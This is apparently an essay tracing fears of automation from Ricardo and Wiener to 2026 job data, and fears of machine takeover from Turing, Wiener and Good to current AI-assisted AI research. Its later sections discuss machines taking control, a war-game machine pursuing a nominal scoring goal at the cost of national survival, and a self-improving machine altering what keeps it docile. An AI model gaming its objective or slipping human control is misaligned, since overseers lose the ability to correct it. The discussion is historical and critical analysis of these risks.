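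His example concerns a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities, with a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000 of it, and he pays wages from the other £13,000. In an ordinary year his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. He takes £2,000 as profit, which is 10% of his whole capital, and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. Then one year he has half of his men build a machine.

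| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit taken | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

In the year the machine is built, the employer pays the usual wages but gets back only half the usual necessities, along with the machine itself, worth £7,500. After he takes his profit, £5,500 is left for wages. His capital is still £20,000, but £7,500 of it has moved from the wage fund into the machine. The workers this sum used to employ, about 58% of the total, are now redundant. From then on, the machine and the remaining men need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year, after repairs, to replace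 the wage fund and pay the same profit.

Ricardo concluded that a country's net produce can hold steady or grow while its gross produce shrinks. Net produce is what remains for owners after they have replaced their capital, while workers live from the gross produce. He had previously assumed that the two rose together.

Ricardo argued that an owner could gain from building a machine even if his profit stayed at £2,000, because that sum would buy more once machinery had made goods cheaper. He also thought that the first owner to adopt a machine earns extra profit until his competitors copy him.

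The loss need not last, because cheaper goods make it easier for the owner to save, and he can spend his savings on wages. Suppose he puts half of his profit into the wage fund every year and still earns 10% on everything. The fund passes £13,000 again in the seventh year, which is a long time for a family to go without wages. If he saves only a quarter of his profit, it takes thirteen years. Ricardo did not do this calculation, but he expected new savings to make up the loss "soon". He also weakened his case by admitting that inventions arrive gradually, so that owners mostly pay for machines out of new savings and seldom take money from the wage fund. The demand for labour then keeps growing, but more slowly than capital.

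Ricardo nevertheless opposed state attempts to discourage machinery. He argued that they would drive capital abroad, and that the demand for labour it had supported at home would disappear altogether. The country would also end up exporting goods that took two days' labour to make in exchange for goods that took its neighbours one. On this reasoning, a government can be right to allow a machine even when workers are right that it harms them, because other countries will use it anyway.

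### The compensation argument

The usual reply to the fear of machines is what economists call the compensation argument. Machinery lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and making those things creates new jobs. Ricardo held a similar view but gave it up.

Ricardo had used stockings as an example. If machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many, half of the stocking workers will lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still exists, and its owner will want to use it to make something else that people will buy. Ricardo quotes Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits how much food anyone wants, whereas the desire for clothes, houses and furniture has no certain boundary.

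The long-term record supports the view that technology does not cause massive job losses. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, notes that by the 1500s farming occupied 60% of the population in parts of Europe. In industrialised countries today it occupies less than 10% of the workforce, and most other workers do jobs that a medieval farmer could not have imagined. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, also find no history of massive job losses from technology. All six work for Google or its parent company, which have a commercial interest in AI, but the evidence from farming does not depend on their paper.

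But this argument holds only if someone spends the money the machine saves, and does so where the displaced workers can take the new jobs, which is why Ricardo worried about capital going abroad. The workers also need time to learn those jobs. Weber thinks that employment adjusts smoothly as long as change is slow enough for young people to train for new roles. Faster change makes large numbers of people redundant in mid-career, as he says happened in the districts where the Luddites rebelled.

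The most important condition for this kind of compensation is that people must do the new work better or more cheaply than machines can. In an example from Ricardo's chapter, a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them could support horses instead, and that the horses would yield him more. Output rises, unlike in the example of the capitalist, but the fifty men still lose their jobs because their food now goes to the horses. Ricardo thought they might find work in manufacturing or as servants if the farm's produce increased enough. They could do so because horses cannot do those jobs.

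### The factory without employees

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first performed the following year, is about a machine without the horse's limits. A company sells artificial workers called robots, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its manager promises that they will make goods so cheap that poverty will vanish and nobody will have to work. First, workers lose their jobs and smash the robots. Governments arm robots against the workers and then use them to fight wars. People stop having children, and in the end the robots kill everyone except one builder, who still works with his hands. Čapek's audience could recognise the manager's argument without believing in artificial people, because it is the compensation argument without the claim that machines create new jobs.

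Nemenyi (2023) finds the richest philosophical discussion of the robot since then in the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener also took the issue to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, in a letter dated 13 August 1949 and available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). A large corporation had asked for his advice on automatic control, and he told Reuther what he would recommend. The company should build a cheap, small, fast computer that took readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, turned shafts, and used further sensors to check the shafts' position. Engineers could set up the same apparatus for many different jobs, so it would lead to "the factory without employees".

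Wiener warned that the new machine would replace human judgement, as earlier machines had replaced human energy. This would remove the refuge that Ricardo had left to the farmhands. Wiener guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers away and forced industry to replace them quickly.

He had turned the corporation down, but he expected somebody else to advise it before long. So he offered the union a choice and promised his support either way. The union could help produce the machines and keep the profits for the benefit of labour, or it could try to suppress the idea completely.

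Wiener repeated the warning in an article he wrote for the New York Times in 1949. In a passage that BeyondTHC quotes, he wrote that the machines could reduce the value of a routine factory worker until he was "not worth hiring at any price". *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013) recounts that the Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, which Wiener supplied, but the paper never printed it. The article went unread until a researcher found it in the university's archives in December 2012, so it could not have influenced policy. Reuther did receive the letter, however, and the Reuther Library holds copies of their correspondence on labour and automated manufacturing.

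The ten to twenty years in Wiener's forecast ended in 1969, when American unemployment was unusually low, and the mass unemployment he predicted had not happened. He was right about the technology but expected it too soon. Weber reports that companies have since built factories that run without people.

### The alarm of 1964

By the early 1960s many Americans shared Wiener's fear. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public over computers that could run assembly lines, do secretarial work and perhaps replace managers. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed with it broadly but not entirely. The committee described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation",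 and gave most space to cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It believed this combination could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour.

"The Triple Revolution" (1964) cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960 and unemployment that had stayed at 5.5% or above. It estimated that more than eight million jobless people wanted work, about twice the official count. It also estimated that private industry's own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, and predicted that private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if computers spread through the service industries as well.

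The signatories wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it had a job, rather than slow the machines down. They also wanted it to spend heavily on teachers, housing and public works during the transition. Two of them, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, disagreed with the transition proposals because they thought machines would take most of the new jobs too.

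The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress gave the official answer in *Technology and the American Economy*, published in February 1966. Its fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The members found that productivity had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. They called the increase substantial but saw no sharp break and expected none in the next ten years. One reason was that a major discovery typically took about 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy, so the inventions that would matter by 1976 were already known.

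The commission applied the stocking arithmetic to national unemployment. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, with an allowance for shorter hours. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed slow spending for the unemployment of the 1950s.

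This is good evidence against the memorandum, because tax cuts should not have reduced unemployment so easily if cybernation had been its main cause. Ben Seligman, an economist who had signed the memorandum, argued in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that growth did not help the people who most needed work. He wrote that mature industries such as steel, cars and clothing could meet the normal growth in demand with fewer workers. He was right about some industries. The commission counted 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs in factories than at the end of the Korean War. But it also found that young, unskilled and Black workers had gained more than their share of the new employment during 1965.

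The Vietnam War makes the result harder to interpret. Ricardo had pointed out that a country at war employs many more men than it will need afterwards, and the commission admitted that it could not tell how much labour Vietnam would absorb. But the war cannot explain the whole improvement. Conversable Economist (2014) puts unemployment at about 5.0% in August 1964, before the United States sent large numbers of troops, and at 3.8% when the commission reported. Unemployment fell to around 3.5% in 1969, and private employers added millions of jobs over those years, which the signatories had thought unlikely.

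### Did the warnings change anything?

The memorandum reached the White House, where Lee White, one of President Johnson's lawyers, answered it on 6 April 1964. His reply mostly listed things Johnson had already done. Johnson had announced his war on poverty and asked Congress for a commission on technological change, and the signatories' own covering letter mentions the new commission on automation. The memorandum therefore came too late to have prompted these measures.

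The wider fear of automation better explains why Congress created the commission. The US Senate held a hearing on the proposed commission in July 1964, published in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), and Congress passed the law in August. After studying the law's wording and history, the commission had no doubt that Congress was worried about technology and persistent unemployment. High unemployment alone might have led Congress to act, but it would not explain a commission on automation. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's job was to "exorcise" the fear of technological unemployment.

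The commission largely did so, but its remedies resembled those of the people it contradicted. It recommended spending about $2 billion to create some 500,000 public-service jobs, and it asked Congress to study a minimum income for every family. Congress never enacted a general income floor. It did fund public-service jobs in 1971, but unemployment had risen by then, which is a simpler explanation for the funding than the commission's recommendation.

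Wiener's influence is harder to trace. Reuther had read his warning, but as a union president he had plenty of other reasons to worry about automation. Sixteen years later, he and two other union leaders on the commission complained that its report lacked urgency. In their comment, they cited growth in productivity and the labour force and did not mention Wiener.

### Young workers in 2026

Findings on AI and jobs have so far been closer to the commission's picture than to the memorandum's. The Danish and American studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on total employment. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "Canaries" study (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*). They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their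 peers.

The 19% gap is relative to a comparison group, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and rose by 11% in the comparison group. It can also widen without any dismissals if firms stop hiring beginners.

AI is a plausible cause, since beginners often do the routine parts of a job, and those may be the parts that AI does best. But interest rates also rose steeply after 2021, and technology companies, which have many of the exposed jobs, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. An ordinary slump also affects young workers before older ones, because a firm short of money usually freezes hiring before it dismisses anyone. The commission made a similar point in 1966, when it wrote that total demand largely decides how hard it is for newcomers to find work. A better check would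 be to compare young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm, and to see whether the gap closes when hiring recovers. If it kept widening through a recovery, the evidence that AI is the cause would be much stronger.

So far, the finding is compatible with the compensation argument, because people in their early twenties have time to train for other work. It would be more worrying if the gap spread to workers in their forties, or if the jobs that young people moved into became exposed too.

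### From lost wages to lost bargaining power

Some older writers feared that workers would lose their bargaining power as well as their income. Wiener told Reuther that anyone who competes with slave labour, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical", must accept the conditions of slaves. A strike normally gives both sides a reason to settle, because the employer loses output while the workers lose wages. If machines can do the work, the employer loses no output and can let the strike continue. Wiener suggested that the union help to produce the machines, which would have brought labour some of the profits, but he did not claim that this would restore the power to strike.

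Ricardo never drew this political conclusion, but he supplied a premise for it. He argued that a capitalist whose profit is the same either way has no financial reason to care whether the gross income is £3,000 or £15,000, even though the larger income would support far more people.

The Ad Hoc Committee extended the argument from the factory to the state, writing that displaced workers come to depend on a patchwork of unemployment insurance and welfare payments, and so live on what others decide to give them. It wanted unions to organise the unemployed so that these "voiceless people" could be heard, and it wanted income to be a right, not a favour that could be withdrawn. In *R.U.R.*, the workers lose even the power to riot, because the soldiers sent against them are also machines.

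One objection is that people without jobs can still vote. Retired people do no paid work, and politicians try hard to win their votes. The figures that the National Commission published in 1966 give some support to both sides. Social insurance, which people had earned through their wages, paid over $28 billion a year to about 20 million Americans as a matter of right. Public assistance, which required proof of need, reached less than a quarter of the 35 million who were poor, and the programme for families with dependent children paid an average of $34 a month per person. So Americans without jobs could get reasonable support from the government, but mainly if they had once earned wages. Poor families were also a minority with few powerful allies, whereas if the whole population lost its wages, the people affected would be a majority of voters. Their votes would protect them for as long as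 the government had to respect those votes. Some writers now doubt that this would last in a state that no longer needed its citizens' work.

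## Machines more intelligent than their makers

In the late 1940s British newspapers began to doubt something that even a worker replaced by a machine might assume, that people would go on designing the machines and deciding what they are for. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, a wartime commander, announced a "revolution of the mind" in a speech that papers reported around the world. According to Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, he said that an "electronic brain" was believed possible. He expected machines to exercise "choice and judgement" and even to play "a rather mediocre game of chess".

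Some journalists warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs", or that people might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When engineers showed the public a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Alan Turing had designed, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". There was wild optimism too. Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, thought it might solve philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind.

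Very little of this came from watching computers at work. When Mountbatten spoke, nobody had yet run a program on an electronic computer that stored its own instructions. That first happened in June 1948, on a small test machine at the University of Manchester.

In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, where Turing also worked, argued in a public lecture that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. When The Times asked Turing for a reply, he said he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. A Benedictine monk then wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate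 themselves from Turing's programme. Turing therefore knew what reaction to expect when he spoke on the radio in 1951.

### Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing's two BBC talks of 1951 reach different conclusions, though popular accounts often merge them. Turing presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on The '51 Society, a discussion programme made in Manchester. He began with the commonplace that "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he said people usually accept without question. He then described a machine that learns from a teacher. "Pleasure" signals tend to fix the machine's current habits, and "pain" signals break them up so that it tries something else.

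Towards the end of "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. But his reasons support only the claim that machines would become more intelligent. He did not mention that, to take control, they would also need some way of acting on the world and some goal that control would serve, and that people would have to fail to stop them.

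*Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) was broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May and repeated on 3 July. It mainly argues that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. A digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can imitate any other machine, so if any machine deserves to be called a brain, a digital computer does too. Turing then said that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which people don't worry about because pigs and rats have shown no sign of it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, calling it "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all,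 it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

In the Third Programme talk, people may still be able to switch the machines off and yet lose their place as the most intelligent species. Diane Proudfoot's *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) obscures the difference between this displacement and a loss of control by using the words "And then, he said" to join the line about the next millennium to the line about machines taking control. This creates a dated forecast of a takeover, which Turing gave in neither talk. Oxford University Press makes a similar mistake by treating his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that the remark about pigs and rats was ironic, although the two came from different talks.

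Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the vision of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot called Turing's attitude "gentle mockery" but granted that it had a serious edge. Denis Williams, a Cambridge friend, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", which supports both readings.

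Turing made this point repeatedly, which is the best evidence that he meant it seriously. In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, the first objection to intelligent machinery he listed was people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellect. He thought this unwillingness was as common among intellectuals as among anyone else, and observed that they had "more to lose". In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, he called much the same attitude the "heads in the sand" objection. He offered no comfort about the consequences on either occasion, and said only that disliking a possibility does not make it impossible.

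The joke seems to have been aimed mostly at scholars who felt superior because they were clever. Turing almost certainly believed that machines could surpass people. It is much less clear whether he expected them to rule, because he predicted this in only one of the talks and supported it by referring to a satirical novel.

### Wiener and the machine that beat its programmer

Norbert Wiener, who had warned the car workers' union about wages in 1949, later made an argument about control that does not require a machine to be more intelligent than people in general. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People who held this belief concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

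Wiener's main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and then makes the move with the highest score. An opponent soon finds that such a machine plays rigidly and can beat it twice with the same trick. A learning machine stops from time to time to review its past games, calculates which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and uses those from then on.

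Wiener compared this with the way Admiral Nelson fought. Nelson did not assume a perfect enemy. He knew from earlier battles how inexperienced the continental fleets were, and took risks that would have been foolish against a better navy. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the checkers machine could beat the man who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy at finishing off a won game. At chess, machines played like fair amateurs, and some of Wiener's friends expected a program of master strength within 10 to 25 years. (One called Belle earned the title of master in 1983, just in time.)

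Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But he concluded from the checkers machine that if a machine works much faster than they do, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to avoid it even though the brakes work. He also compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The operator may likewise have an off switch but not know when to press it.

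Wiener's most alarming example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what a country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. He therefore warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

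The argument holds only if the action is hard to undo as well as fast. Even a baffling checkers program is harmless, because the worst it can do is win a game. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Speed is not the problem in that example, since the owner had six months in which he could have checked the warehouse. The war game is a better example because it combines a badly chosen goal with an action that nobody can undo.

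### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that a machine outputs only what has been put into it, apart from occasional malfunctions, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

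This is a good answer to one part of Wiener's article, his argument that a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have managed their Roman masters. But a slave manages his master because he has wishes of his own. If a machine has none, the comparison gives no reason to expect the rule by machines that Butler described.

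Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's war game example, because that machine has no wishes either. It causes disaster by doing exactly what its programmers told it to do. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" even supports Wiener's argument. If a programmer intends the machine to score points, whatever scores points becomes a subsidiary intention, including actions he would have forbidden if he had thought of them.

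Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in is true in the sense that the axioms of geometry already contain every theorem. The program and the record of past games together determined the checkers machine's weights. But Samuel could not have written those weights down beforehand, or the machine would not have needed to learn them. His objection, as quoted, addresses only one of Wiener's premises, the suggestion that machines might come to have aims of their own, and does not deal with speed.

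In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He was still annoyed almost two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on another of Wiener's papers. In drafts of his comments, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. He also objected to people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is his strongest point, because somebody chose the rules of the war game and a machine without a will cannot be blamed for them. Wiener could have agreed, since he was writing for the people who choose the rules.

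In the same drafts, Samuel admitted that computers had succeeded in handling information, which Wiener had once thought beyond them, and that the latest chips would have made Wiener more worried. Samuel judged the fears unjustified, but the lack of a disaster by 1981 did not show that Wiener was wrong. Wiener had warned about what would happen if a government let a learning machine decide when to launch its missiles, and none was known to have done so.

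### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician, worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where the two talked about intelligent machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Like Wiener, he thought that safety depended on the machine's purpose, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

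Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested how people might build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals and only about the last million to produce people, so he reasoned that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of the baby Isaac Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

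The best-known version appeared three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument that follows has six steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
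3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".
5. The intelligence of people would be left far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

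The definition takes for granted that the machine is a better designer than any person, so it leaves out most of the difficulty of building one. Good discussed that difficulty in a reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when there was an easier way to make human brains. Barrat quotes the reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could get an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost", but he gave no calculation.

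Barrat notes that people who quote the argument usually leave out the proviso about docility. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* prints it in full, along with Good's complaint that hardly anyone raised the point outside science fiction. The proviso is odd because Good expects to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but only a machine already under control can be trusted to answer honestly. The machine's docility also has to survive every redesign. In 1962 Good had worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead. This would remove its reason to refuse but also let it alter whatever had made it docile.

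### Does each improvement make the next one harder?

I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this depends on a premise he did not state. Better designers make faster progress only if they improve at least as quickly as the remaining problems get harder.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each generation of machines is *g* times better at design than the last, and each improvement is *h* times harder to find than the one before. If the first improvement takes *T*₁ months, the *n*th takes

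*T*ₙ = *T*₁ × (*h*/*g*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table shows the months needed for each improvement when every generation is twice as good a designer as the last (*g* = 2) and the first improvement takes a year.

| Difficulty of each new improvement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harder (*h* = 1) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Twice as hard (*h* = 2) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times as hard (*h* = 3) | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.75 |

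If improvements get no harder, an unlimited number of them would fit into two years. Some physical limit would have to stop this before then, but the burst of progress could still be enormous. If each improvement is three times as hard as the last, progress slows almost to a halt. Good's argument therefore allows improvements to get harder, as long as their difficulty grows more slowly than skill.

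In the middle row, every improvement takes a year, so there is no explosion, but after ten years the machines are still about a thousand times better at design than at the start. Machines could therefore far surpass people without an explosion, although people would have more time to respond.

In an early objection, printed as a note after the 1962 essay, Good's editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good had thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has since restated the issue as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He describes it as an open problem.

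### AI research by AI in 2026

There is now evidence on the question, though most of it comes from companies that sell AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

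These findings are more consistent than they appear. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 26% would therefore speed research up by only about a third, and AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. Writing 80% of the code would make research five times as fast if research consisted only of writing code, but researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results.

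Other reports suggest that judgement is among the abilities AI still lacks. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had tested agents on unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering for two projects, but the original researchers rejected both results.

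A measure from outside the laboratories also shows no recent acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capability index and found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That period includes the months when Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply. However, equal gains on the index need not mean equal progress, and companies also spent much more on computing over those two years. Without the extra spending, progress might have slowed, which would mean that the problems are getting harder.

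AI systems now help to design better AI systems, as in the early steps of Good's argument. But the argument also requires this help to compound, and nobody has shown that it does. The present figures are poor evidence that it never will, because under the formula the speed-up rises very steeply as the automated share of the work nears 100%. Automating 90% of the work gives a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% gives a hundredfold one. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones, if the last tasks can be automated. The large gains may never arrive if those tasks include experiments that cannot be sped up.

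### What the three men changed

There is no sign that Turing, Wiener or Good changed any government's policy on intelligent machines in his lifetime (Turing died in 1954). The monk who wrote to The Times in 1949 had asked how far "the rulers of our country" might come to share Turing's opinions, but the government had plenty of reasons to pay for computers that did not depend on whether they could think.

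Wiener had the best opportunity to influence government decisions. He first gave his 1960 argument as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and Science then published it, so people who advised the government could easily have read it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine Fortune, began with Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener had also used, but this shows only that the framing was popular. No official is known to have given Wiener's argument as a reason for a decision, and generals would have wanted to stay in charge of their missiles without it.

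In 1962 Good proposed that there should eventually be only one of his "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict, but governments did not take up the idea. He thought that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably decide to join together, perhaps at a summit conference held by satellite. He called this "a possible route to world government".

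Good later became much more pessimistic. In 1998, at 82, he wrote a short account of his life for an award ceremony. Barrat, who obtained a copy after Good's death in 2009, reports that Good now suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the account aloud at the ceremony, and Good's former assistant was probably the only other person who knew it existed.

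## Fear of a rival state run by machines

In 1998 I. J. Good said that international competition made it impossible to stop machines from taking over. Fifty years earlier Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, had asked what a calculating machine could do for the government that owned it. Dubarle, who had trained in mathematical logic according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, was reviewing Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* for Le Monde two months after the book came out. In the review, published on 28 December 1948 and reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), he called the new machines probably more important than the atomic bomb.

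Dubarle built his case from machines that existed or nearly did. Gun-aiming devices already predicted where a pilot under fire would probably fly next, and engineers could probably build a machine that chose good chess moves. John von Neumann had shown how to analyse conflicts between people as games. Dubarle imagined combining these advances in a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) that would collect figures on production, markets and opinion, work out how people were likely to respond to each possible measure, and pick the best one. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game, and could leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without needing to use force.

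Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because people change the rules of the game while they play it. Only weeks before he wrote, the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted that President Truman would lose his election. Dubarle saw only two ways to make such predictions stable. Most people would have to be too ignorant to react to them, or they would have to leave their decisions to a few leaders. A government that wanted the machine to work would therefore have a reason to keep its citizens ignorant. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that hardly any true computers existed when Dubarle wrote. By September 1950 Dubarle was assuring readers of the magazine *Esprit* that they had plenty of time to think about it.

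Wiener quoted much of the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book on cybernetics, but he disagreed about the danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to rule anybody by itself. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had invented them. He also saw strong signs that the Russians, like the Americans, were studying the military uses of game theory, though he gave few details. An American official who agreed that the danger depended on who used the machine would worry more about Moscow getting it first than about the machine itself.

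### Moscow changes its mind

When Wiener's book appeared in 1950, Soviet journalists were denouncing cybernetics. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), traces the campaign to that January's cover of Time magazine, which showed an American computer and carried the question of whether man could build a superman. In May Boris Agapov, science editor of the Literary Gazette, mocked the capitalists' dream of replacing workers and soldiers with obedient robots. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii borrowed from Agapov and added that cyberneticians wanted to exterminate most of humanity. Neither man had read Wiener. Gerovitch (2001), in *Russian Scandals*, likens Soviet readings of cybernetics to a parlour game in which a message changes as players whisper it round a circle.

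The Soviet military was building computers in secret. In January 1950 the government set two teams to compete for a large, fast machine for military calculations. The winning design, Strela, was used in work on the hydrogen bomb, and seven of the machines went into service. The specialists avoided any word that sounded like cybernetics, so they called a computer's memory its "storage".

After Stalin died in 1953, Soviet scientists could defend cybernetics openly. In August 1955 three of them did so in a philosophy journal that had earlier attacked it. Scientists in fields that Stalin had suppressed then used the new name for protection, and genetics became "biological cybernetics". In October 1961 the Communist Party adopted a programme that counted cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism. That month the Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*,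 in which the computing specialist Anatolii Kitov looked forward to "a single automated system of control of the national economy". This was a version of Dubarle's machine limited to the economy, in which regional computer centres would gather economic data and a national network would connect them.

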